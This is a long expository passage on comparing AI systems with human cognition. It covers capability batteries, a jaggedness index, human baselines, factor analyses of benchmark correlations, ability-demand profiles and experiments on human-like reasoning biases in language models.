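Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This holds for each faculty separately, but the people it outscores on memory may not be the ones it outscores on reasoning. Few people are above the median on everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be, and if scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one in 11 would be. A system that just passes the median on all ten is therefore more evenly capable than most individuals, and a system below the median on one or two may be no more uneven than an ordinary person.

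Burnell and colleagues do not count processing speed among their ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware, but they still consider it important. A driverless car has to recognise a hazard in time to avoid it, and a system that fixes a software bug in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Recording speed separately for each faculty would show how a system's speed varies between them. The CHC-based battery instead includes speed in the total score, so a system that moves a pointer slowly scores lower overall.

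The paper by Burnell and colleagues, published in March 2026, profiles three hypothetical AI systems and contains no results for a real one. They say that good tests are particularly scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that they are working with academic researchers to build held-out tests. Users of the framework will also have to estimate how uncertain each score is, since a model can give very different answers to the same task.

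### An index of jaggedness

A total or a percentile indicates how well a system does. Morris and colleagues want to measure how unevenly it does, compared with people. They begin by converting each test result into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the system is above or below the human average. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread.) If *x* is the system's score, *μ* the human average and *σ* the human standard deviation, then

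z = (x − μ) / σ

Some systems outperform people so far that one result would swamp all the others. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the z-score at a limit *C*, such as 3: anything above 3 becomes 3, and anything below −3 becomes −3. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across *N* tests, where *z̄* is their average:

J = √{[(z<sub>1</sub> − z̄)<sup>2</sup> + … + (z<sub>N</sub> − z̄)<sup>2</sup>] / N}

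An index of 0 means that the system is equally far above or below the human average on every test. With two tests, the index is half the gap between the z-scores.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two of Google's models. The mathematics test is AIME 2025, a 15-question US contest on which people averaged 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The visual reasoning test is ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles on which people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

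| System | AIME score | AIME z-score | ARC-AGI-1 score | ARC-AGI-1 z-score | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Hypothetical perfect scorer | 15 | 2.50 | 100% | 1.57 | 0.47 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, and the visual z-score is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. They differ by about 3.01, so the index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tests, but much more on the visual one, and its index fell to 0.91. Morris and colleagues interpret this as a smoother profile.

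The last row is not from their paper. A system that answered every question correctly would still look jagged, with an index of 0.47, because the top mark is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics but only 1.57 above it in visual reasoning. It could reach an index of 0 only by getting worse at mathematics, dropping from 15 correct answers to an average of about 11.7. As systems approach full marks, the index increasingly reflects how hard people found each test.

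Ordinary people would also have indexes above 0. If scores on two tests were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, people's indexes would average about 0.40, so the perfect scorer would be only slightly more jagged than a typical person. A useful index for AI systems would need this comparison with individual people, because a group's average profile is smoother than that of almost anyone in it.

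The index also depends on the choice of tests. If researchers added a second mathematics contest on which Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a z-score of 1.99, its index would fall from 1.50 to 1.42. The example also uses different human groups, comparing the model with experts on mathematics and with the general population on visual reasoning. Its z-score in mathematics would presumably be much higher against the general population. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers to illustrate the method and do not endorse these two tests, so the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 is not good evidence that AI systems in general are becoming less jagged.

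### Finding a fair human baseline

All these methods depend on human scores, which are often less reliable than the AI scores they are compared with. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues of how researchers compare people with AI models. Wei and colleagues found that published comparisons routinely lacked important details. They also wrote a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, applied it to a large sample of published baselines, and found systematic shortcomings.

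Another checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It recommends that developers report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three AI model reports from spring 2025 with this standard and finds noticeable differences. It recommends that developers publish more sample questions and describe in more detail how they prompted and equipped their models.

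A small sample of people gives an uncertain average score. With the standard deviation that Morris and colleagues use for ARC-AGI-1, the average of 20 people could easily be 10 percentage points too high or too low. Gemini 3 Pro scored 10.8 points above the human average, so a sample of 20 would barely be enough to show that it was better than the average person. With 1,000 people, the likely error would be about 1.4 points.

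A large sample does not help if the participants have little reason to try, as in Wunderlich's car-wash survey. If the people behind the ARC-AGI-1 average had been paid for correct answers and had scored 80% instead of 64.2%, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 75% would be below average instead of above it, and its z-score would fall from 0.47 to −0.22. Researchers who want to know what people can do need to give them a reason to concentrate, because a model does not get bored, but those who want to know what people usually do may prefer less motivated participants.

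Time limits can change the result in the same way. The CHC-based battery includes tasks such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in 60 seconds, which favours a system that writes quickly. Given an hour, a person might produce just as many good ideas. Either limit is valid, but the shorter one tests speed as well as inventiveness.

It is hard to give people and AI systems equal use of the same tools. Burnell and colleagues note that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its search ability rather than its memory. They would give the human participants the same access. Even then, a person might need ten minutes to read what a model processes in seconds, so the comparison would still depend on the time limit.

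Researchers can also compare how many steps people and systems take. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover, the organisers count how many actions people need to complete each level. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a score based only on completion would not show how efficiently a system had learned the rules. Counting actions lets researchers compare learning without giving credit for fast hardware.

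Contamination occurs when test questions, or very similar ones, appear in a model's training data. People may also have seen test questions before, but few have read most of the published exam papers in their subject. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or using similar new ones and checking whether the score drops. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test involving software vulnerabilities, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. Familiarity may explain part of the difference, but the newer vulnerabilities may also have been harder to exploit. Giving both versions to human experts would help separate these explanations, because a drop in their scores would suggest that the new version was harder.

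### Humanity's Last Exam and breadth

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult questions written by specialists in many academic subjects. Nobody is an expert in all of these subjects, so the exam tests a kind of breadth that the CHC-based battery leaves out. With tools, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%, according to noze. The other three models with a reported score got between 63.6% and 65.0%.

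The exam has no baseline of individual people who took all of it under the same conditions. Such a person would do badly. Suppose an exam covers 100 subjects equally, and a specialist answers 90% of the questions in her own subject, 30% in each of three neighbouring subjects and 2% in each of the other 96. Her total would be just under 4%. A system that got 60% in every subject would score about 16 times her total, even though she would easily outscore it in her own subject.

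Whether the system has exceeded "human level" then depends on whether one compares it with one person or a team. A team of 100 such specialists, each answering questions in their own subject, would score 90%. The system is far broader than any one member of the team but scores lower than the team as a whole. It may still be more convenient, because one user can ask it about any subject without finding the right specialist.

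A total of about 60% is not enough to show that a system has this breadth, because it could come from scoring 60% in every subject or from scoring 100% in three-fifths of them and zero in the rest. Separate results for each subject would distinguish these cases. Tools also complicate the comparison, because a specialist with a search engine and plenty of time would probably score higher outside her field than the 2% assumed above. The scores are strong evidence that current systems can answer difficult questions in more subjects than an unaided person could, but they do not show how much better the systems do than a person with the same tools.

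### Whether the tests measure the same ability in a machine

Psychologists judge a test partly by whether its scores correlate with scores on related tests and predict what people can do outside the test. They have gathered this evidence from people. An AI system might pass or fail the same test for different reasons, and its score might then predict something else or nothing.

In people, repeating a list of digits tests working memory, and Fourati cites evidence that limits on working memory also limit reasoning and learning. A simple computer program that can repeat a million digits would score far above the human range, but it can't reason about any of them, so its score isn't evidence that it could follow a complicated argument.

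IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes two errors that tests can produce. In a false positive, a test taker appears clever because of a shortcut, like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's nonverbal cues. In a false negative, a test taker appears stupid because it is unfamiliar with the procedure or cannot perceive the question properly.

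One likely false negative is GPT-4's score of zero on a set of tasks that includes spotting a missing letter and counting the letter "r" in "raspberry". A person who failed these tasks would probably have trouble reading, but GPT-4 got full marks for writing. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the zero to GPT-4's difficulty with the contents of tokens, which often contain several letters.

On Raven's matrices, poor perception can be mistaken for poor reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as written descriptions instead of images. The rule behind each puzzle was the same, so much of the weakness on the picture version seems to come from difficulty seeing the shapes. The written version still does not show how the models compare with people, because a description already identifies some of what is important in the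 picture. A fair human baseline would require people to solve the puzzles from the same descriptions.

Burnell and colleagues answer the objection by limiting what they claim their battery measures. It assesses what a system can accomplish, not how, so a machine may use any method that works. This is a good answer for someone who only needs the tested tasks done, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to predict how a system will handle other tasks, because that prediction depends on the method. Burnell and colleagues recognise this limit. They say researchers still need to demonstrate how each faculty relates to practical performance, and they recommend testing a system directly on its intended work before deploying it.

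They also recommend testing each faculty with several kinds of task, such as multiple-choice questions, open questions, text and images. A shortcut that works on one format may fail on another, so a system that does well on all of them is more likely to have the general ability. Hendrycks and colleagues take a similar precaution by describing broad tasks instead of relying on fixed sets of questions, and they usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. But broad tasks require examiners to use their judgement, so two examiners could give the same system different scores.

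These precautions make false positives less likely, but they do not show that human categories are the right ones for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that on-the-spot reasoning predicts people's scores on other tests well but may not do the same for AI systems. That is one reason they give all ten abilities equal weight. Human categories can also miss machine abilities. Burnell and colleagues mention lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and producing images directly.

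Even with better questions, resolving the objection would require researchers to test many AI systems, check which abilities rise and fall together, and see whether the scores predict performance on work outside the battery.

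## Statistical studies: whether AI abilities go together as human abilities do

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to have a good memory and to be quick at spatial puzzles. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single underlying ability, *g* for general intelligence, could explain it. According to Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. (A correlation of 0 means that one score is no guide to the other, and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together.)

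Researchers can test whether AI abilities go together as human abilities do by treating each model as a test-taker. If they do, a high score in mathematics is some evidence that a model is also good at programming and reading; otherwise, examiners can infer little about one ability from a test of another.

### How factor analysis works

Suppose many people take three tests, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8. A statistician first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. The total variance of the three tests is then 3.

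Next, we add each person's three scores and divide the sum by √3. The variance of the sum is 3 from the tests themselves plus 6 × 0.8 from their correlations, or 7.8. Dividing by √3 divides the variance by 3, leaving 2.6. The combined score therefore accounts for 2.6 of the 3 units of variance, or 87%. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for only 1 unit, or 33%.

This method is called principal component analysis, and the combined score that accounts for the most variance is the first component. Factor analysis is closely related, but it separates what the tests share from what is specific to each one, including luck. In the example, one general factor would account for 80% of the variance, slightly less than the first component does.

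The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the component accounts for 67% of the variance with three tests, 60% with five and 54% with 12. A study with few tests can therefore find a larger share than a study with many, even if the abilities are no more closely related. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

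### Three factors or one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors described the results better than one, and together they explained 82% of the variance. The factors were comprehension (such as summarising an article), reasoning (such as solving mathematical problems) and language modelling (predicting the next token). The correlation between comprehension and reasoning was 0.51. Between language modelling and reasoning it was only 0.22, and with so few models the true value could easily be zero.

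The three-factor model fitted the data poorly. A second method, which works better with small samples, produced much the same factors, but it used the same 29 models and so could not correct for anything unusual about them. The reasoning factor depends heavily on two closely related OpenAI models, which scored 3.11 and 3.58 on it, while the next best scored 1.04.

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

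This is a stronger general factor than psychologists usually find in people. Part of the difference comes from measurement, because models do not get tired and can answer thousands of questions, so luck affects their scores less. Correcting for this with the reliability figures that Ilić and Gignac cite would raise the average correlation between tests to roughly 0.54 to 0.63 for people and 0.75 for models. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human battery, and none measured spatial ability. But people's scores on even the verbal parts of a standard intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 on average.

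The structure beneath the general factor is less certain. Ilić and Gignac expected four separate abilities below it, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. Their final model has a general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and they chose it only after simpler models fitted poorly. Testing it on a new set of language models would show whether they had fitted it too closely to the first set.

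Later writers have counted the factors in this result differently. The *ADELE technical blog* counts one, in contrast to the three that Burnell and colleagues found, while *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) counts two. According to the blog, such conflicts arise partly because researchers have not established which tests would cover all of an AI system's relevant abilities. Psychologists needed decades to do this for people. Ilić and Gignac, for instance, had no pure test of next-token prediction, so they could not have found a language-modelling factor.

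### One number for many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the correlations to summarise each model with a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on one scale. If a model has capability *C* and a benchmark has difficulty *D*, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

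expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

The number *a* determines how steeply the score rises with the model's capability. With *a* = 0.1 and *D* = 150, a model at 140 should score 27%, one at 150 should score 50% and one at 160 should score 73%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare models that took different benchmarks. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the units but does not tie them to any human score.

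On this scale, a more capable test-taker should do better on every benchmark, but that pattern does not hold when people are compared with models. The average person outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro on ARC-AGI-1, for example, but would presumably do far worse than the model on the AIME mathematics contest. The index can show that one model is generally ahead of another, but a "human-level" line on its chart would be misleading.

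AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of models on different benchmarks. The median for pairs of benchmarks in the same field differed by only 0.11 from the median for pairs in different fields, such as mathematics and coding. Some models depart from this pattern, and Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For example, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 is better at mathematics than its overall performance would suggest.

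Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of newer benchmarks in which the first component explains about half the variance. The second component, only slightly larger than expected from random data, separates models good at working through tasks on a computer from models good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models at the computer-task end were all versions of Claude, and the five at the other end, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated the many missing scores from those of similar models, which can make results look more regular than they are.

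### The pooling problem

If children aged five to fifteen took tests of vocabulary and arithmetic, the older children would do better on both, so the scores would be highly correlated even if the two abilities were unrelated among children of the same age. A similar problem arises when researchers pool AI models from different years because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task.

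In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed nineteen models that had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in their scores. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark.

If release date explained 60% of the variance in each of the five benchmarks, and the benchmarks had nothing else in common, the correlation between any two would be 0.6. The first component would then explain 68% of the total variance. So a dominant component could appear even if abilities were uncorrelated among models of the same age.

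Krakauer removed the time trend by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. All ten correlations remained positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. Release date therefore explains only part of the relationship between model abilities. For five human tests with correlations of 0.45 to 0.50, the first component would account for 56% to 60%.

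The rest could come from differences in size and training effort, since companies release small, cheap models and large, expensive ones in the same month. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of weights in a model. An analysis that controls only for release date therefore compares models that can still differ greatly in size.

Many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of others, which causes a further problem. Suppose a sample contains 100 versions of one strong model and 100 versions of one weak model. Its 200 entries provide little more information than two test-takers would, and all the tests on which the strong family does better will appear related. Ilić and Gignac got similar results from larger samples with looser filters, but the filter for their main sample compared names and numbers of weights, so two models with a common ancestor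 could both remain.

Krakauer also divided the models by period. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four later ones. He suggests that models are becoming more specialised, but he calls the results provisional, and four models are too few to establish a trend. Correlations also fall when test-takers are about equally good, because luck then explains more of the differences between them. Several of these benchmarks had become easy for the best models, which would also lower the correlations.

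After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is weak evidence of trade-offs between abilities, because the arithmetic alone would produce almost the same average. The benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the first component, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, and the average correlation must be close to −0.25. The positive correlation of 0.59 that remained between contest mathematics and hard science questions is more informative.

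### From many models to one mind

A general factor describes differences between test-takers. It does not establish that any test-taker uses a single ability for every task, and psychologists still disagree about whether people do. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor would also appear if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests happened to share some of them. Models could have a general factor for the same reason, or because larger training runs improve many separate skills at once.

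Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the distinctive profile of Claude models as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in programming and computer tasks had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

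Experiments could test more directly whether the general factor reflects a shared ability or how developers distribute their effort. Researchers could take several copies of one model, train each on a different skill with the same amount of computation, and test them all on skills that none had practised. If training in programming also improved planning and spatial puzzles, that would be evidence for a shared ability. If each copy improved only at what it had practised, the general factor probably reflects developers' effort. Studies without new training could compare models of similar size, age and training effort from unrelated families.

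Epoch AI also proposes finding a benchmark for something unusual that was not in the training data, and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. Researchers also pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so the choice of benchmark could bias the result.

Even proof that a single ability underlies models' scores on different tests would not show that models have human-like profiles, because correlations don't depend on the average score on each test. The correlations would be the same if every model gained 40 points in history or lost 40 in spatial reasoning. All models could be far above people in history and far below them in spatial reasoning and still have a strong general factor. Karpathy's contrast between correlated human abilities and jagged AI therefore combines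 two questions. Model abilities correlate at least as strongly as human ones in these studies, but jaggedness depends on how models' scores compare with people's on each test.

### Scales of ability and demand

To compare levels of ability, researchers need to know how much of each ability a question requires. In 2025 Zhou and colleagues introduced ADeLe, a method in which experts write a scoring guide for each ability and a language model uses it to rate thousands of existing test questions. Researchers can then find the level of demand, for memory as an example, at which a system starts to fail. They can also rate a new task on the same scales and predict whether the system will succeed.

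*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to six models from Google and OpenAI. Two language models rated 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks on their demand for each of 18 abilities, from 0 (not needed) to 5 (very high). Prunty and colleagues dropped two abilities because the ratings for them did not agree, and merged the other 16 into eight because questions that required one often required another.

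| Ability | Estimated level (average of six models) | Correct answers on questions requiring it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 5.59 | 59% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65% |
| Language | 4.02 | 59% |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.70 | 59% |
| Episodic memory (memory for events) | 3.23 | 56% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57% |
| Instrumental reasoning (causes and uses of objects) | 1.22 | 57% |
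| Object permanence (tracking things out of view) | 0.29 | 46% |

The prediction starts with the margin for each ability, which is the system's level minus the level the question requires. For a question that requires level 2 in both language and instrumental reasoning, the average levels in the table give margins of 2.02 and −0.78. Their mean is 0.62, which an S-shaped curve converts into a 65% chance of success if the model's constant term is zero. Prunty and colleagues instead use a rule that gives more weight to the weakest ability, so good language skills only partly make up for weak reasoning about objects, and the chance falls to 46%.

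The differences in the table are less certain than they look. Level 4 in one ability may not be as demanding as level 4 in another, so the figures do not prove that models are better at social cognition than at planning by human standards. The share of correct answers varies much less than the estimated levels, because most questions require several abilities and the statistical model has to divide the credit between them. The estimate for semantic memory is higher than the demand of any question in the battery. The questions were in text and the models had no tools, so giving a model a robot's camera or a program that tracks objects could change the result for object permanence.

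Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they had chosen, and the estimated and true levels had an average correlation of 0.84. This is a useful check on the mathematics, but the simulation used the same rules as the analysis, so it does not show that real models follow those rules. The researchers also asked 410 employees which abilities mattered for their work and scored how well each model suited 18 activities. These scores rank the models but do not give a probability of success, and the researchers did not check them against work the models had done. A stronger test would predict results on new tasks and check whether models succeed about 70% of the time when their predicted chance of success is 70%. The predictions would also have to be better than those based on each model's overall score.

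### Whether progress spreads

Across models of different ages and sizes, progress in one ability predicts progress in others well. A model several years newer than another, for example, will probably be better at mathematics, programming and answering science questions. The prediction is less reliable for models of the same generation, and when developers target one ability in particular.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and answer questions, is an early example. Across the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues studied, it had a correlation of 0.44 with reasoning but −0.50 with language modelling. Their scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned counterpart, InstructGPT, show that the effect varied with size. (The average across all 29 models is 0.)

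| Version, with billions of weights | Language modelling: GPT-3 | Language modelling: InstructGPT | Reasoning: GPT-3 | Reasoning: InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, 2.7 | −0.51 | −4.00 | −0.57 | −0.54 |
| Babbage, 6.7 | −0.14 | −1.65 | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| Curie, 13 | 0.10 | −0.99 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Davinci, 175 (version 003) | 0.13 | 0.47 | −0.02 | 3.58 |

The three smaller InstructGPT models were worse than their GPT-3 counterparts at predicting text and no better at reasoning. The largest was much better at reasoning and slightly better at predicting text. The models in each pair may differ in more than instruction tuning, so these comparisons do not isolate its effect. But they suggest that the same kind of training can broaden a large model's abilities and narrow a small one's.

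Newer systems also show uneven progress. In the study by Prunty and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 for action planning, while the next best model reached 2.37. The six models differed much less in knowledge and language. Instrumental reasoning and object permanence remained among Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakest abilities, but it was still the most suitable model for all 18 work activities, largely because employees considered knowledge, language and planning important for nearly everything they did.

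If gains in one ability do little to improve others, developers can still broaden a system by collecting training data for one subject after another. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to this approach, but expects it to continue only as long as growth and investment pay for the work on each new ability.

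## Controlled experiments: whether models reason as people do

Test scores and correlations do not show how a model reaches its answers. To study this, researchers give people and models the same altered problems and compare their answers, mistakes and effort.

### Four claims

"The model reasons as people do" can mean that it gives the *same answers*, makes the *same errors* (failing on the same problems and choosing the same wrong answers), or shows the *same pattern of effort*, working longest on the problems that take people longest. It can also mean that the model goes through the *same inner steps*, or the same procedure in Marr's sense. A model could match people's answers, errors and effort without sharing their steps, though each further match makes it less likely that the resemblance is a coincidence.

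Agreement on answers is weak evidence by itself that a model reasons as people do. If two solvers use unrelated methods and each gets 90% of a set of two-choice questions right, they will both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they used the same method, they might both be wrong on as many as 10%. Researchers therefore learn most from questions that people often get wrong.

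### Believable conclusions

Many people accept this invalid argument: all students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. The conclusion does not follow, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. The flaw is easier to see when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", although the logical form is the same. Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that people reason more accurately when the content of a problem supports the correct inference.

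Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested people and several older models, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers. People and models both did well on the easiest task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", and content made no detectable difference to their accuracy. On arguments like the one about students, both tended to accept a believable conclusion whether or not it followed. The individual arguments that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models.

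The third task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the solver has to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than 3 can break the rule. Most people choose D and 3, but they do much better if the cards represent drinkers and the rule sets a minimum age for alcohol.

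Models also did better with realistic rules, but their errors differed from people's. They chose the two cards named in the rule less often than people did, and more often chose a card that the rule does not apply to, such as F. The scoring may explain part of this difference, since scoring the models another way made their errors more like people's in some cases. Human participants had to pick exactly two cards, and overall they did no better than the one-in-six chance of guessing correctly. Only the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance on the realistic rules.

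*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used the Wason task and again found that models' performance depended on the subject of the rule. It also compared two explanations of their errors, matching bias (choosing whatever the rule mentions) and confirmation bias (looking for cases that fit the rule). Both predict D and 3 in the original task, but their predictions differ when the rule contains a "not". If the rule says that a card with a D does *not* have a 3, matching bias still predicts D and 3, which is now correct, while confirmation bias predicts D and 7. The models' errors fitted matching bias better.

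Stronger models are much less biased towards believable conclusions. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found this bias in 12 of 14 models, with an average gap of 10.8 percentage points, but the gap varied greatly between models.

| Model | Gap in points | Correct when logic and belief agree | Correct when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
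| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.8 | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4 | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7.9 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 28.0 | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 31.6 | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 46.9 | 82.0% | 35.2% |

Size alone does not explain the differences, because GPT-OSS-20B is smaller than several models with large gaps. Training a model to work through problems in writing does not guarantee a small gap either, as the Qwen model shows. An earlier study, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, reported that such biases disappeared in ChatGPT. However, a model that gets nearly every argument right has little room to show a bias, and harder arguments might bring it back.

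Models can also be more easily swayed than people by nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented, such as marking one option as the default. According to *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, extra reasoning made the strongest models about as resistant to nudges as people are, though not immune. In the tests of GPT-5 with a default option, even the low reasoning setting cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimal one.

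### The same problem in a different form

Analogy problems can also help separate reasoning from familiarity. For example, if "abcd" changes to "abce", then "ijkl" should change to "ijkm". In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 did as well as people or better on many such problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell later tested GPT models with reordered alphabets. People continued to do well, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. A solver who understands the analogy should need only the new order, so the result suggests that the models relied partly on familiar sequences. They may also have had a separate difficulty keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar list. Both studies used models from before 2025, so they don't show how current models perform.

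Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 models to test whether people reason about a problem's structure while models match patterns. In one scenario, soup is on the stove and Ali turns the stove on. The solver chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. If the soup is on the table instead, the intended answer is "colder", but both people and models often chose "warmer". Overall, people gave the intended answer 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

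Details that should make no difference strongly affected people's answers. 79% gave the intended answer when the item on the table was coffee, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. After Ali turned around, people were also better at judging whether a distant city was still north of him than whether a painting was. Carelessness does not fully explain these errors. When 70 other participants saw some questions twice, those who missed a question the first time were about 3.8 times as likely to miss it again.

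The models and people did poorly on many of the same types of question. Across 22 combinations of topic and format, the results of Google's gemma-4-12b correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy, though the model answered only 61% of questions correctly. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%, well above the human average, but their answers were less like people's because they avoided common human mistakes. The claim that models make the same errors as people therefore fits gemma-4-12b much better than it fits the strongest models.

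Some of these errors may not be errors of reasoning. Listeners usually assume that a speaker mentions a stove for a reason, so they may take the stew to be on or near it. When almost everybody gives the "wrong" answer, they most likely understood the story differently from its writer. A model that gives the same answer resembles people in how it interprets the story, which is different from resembling them in how it reasons.

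The same doubt applies to abduction, the search for the best explanation of some facts. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people and eight models the beginnings and ends of short stories and asked which of two events had happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and the performers end up having to make something seem like part of the act. Alec's phone ringing during a performance is a more likely explanation than Alec jumping up in front of everyone.

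People chose the listed answer 78.8% of the time on average. On stories that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong, people's accuracy fell to 48.7%, about what guessing would give. Arthur argues that models that had memorised the answers would have scored almost perfectly, so the shared errors suggest that the models were reasoning. But when people split evenly between two answers, the listed answer may be debatable. Asking people to explain their choices would help to distinguish difficult stories from ambiguous ones.

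### Seconds and tokens

People take longer over hard problems. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, and this text, called a reasoning trace, is longer for some problems than for others. In 2025 Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared people's solving times with the length of models' traces in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They timed people to the millisecond but counted the models' tokens, because the time a model takes depends heavily on its hardware.

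The published study covered seven types of problem. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took both people and models the least effort, and ARC puzzles took the most. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between human time and the length of DeepSeek-R1's trace was 0.57 on average within a type of problem and 0.97 between types. At 0.57, one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other (0.57<sup>2</sup> = 0.32). The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only seven averages, with very easy and very hard types at the ends.

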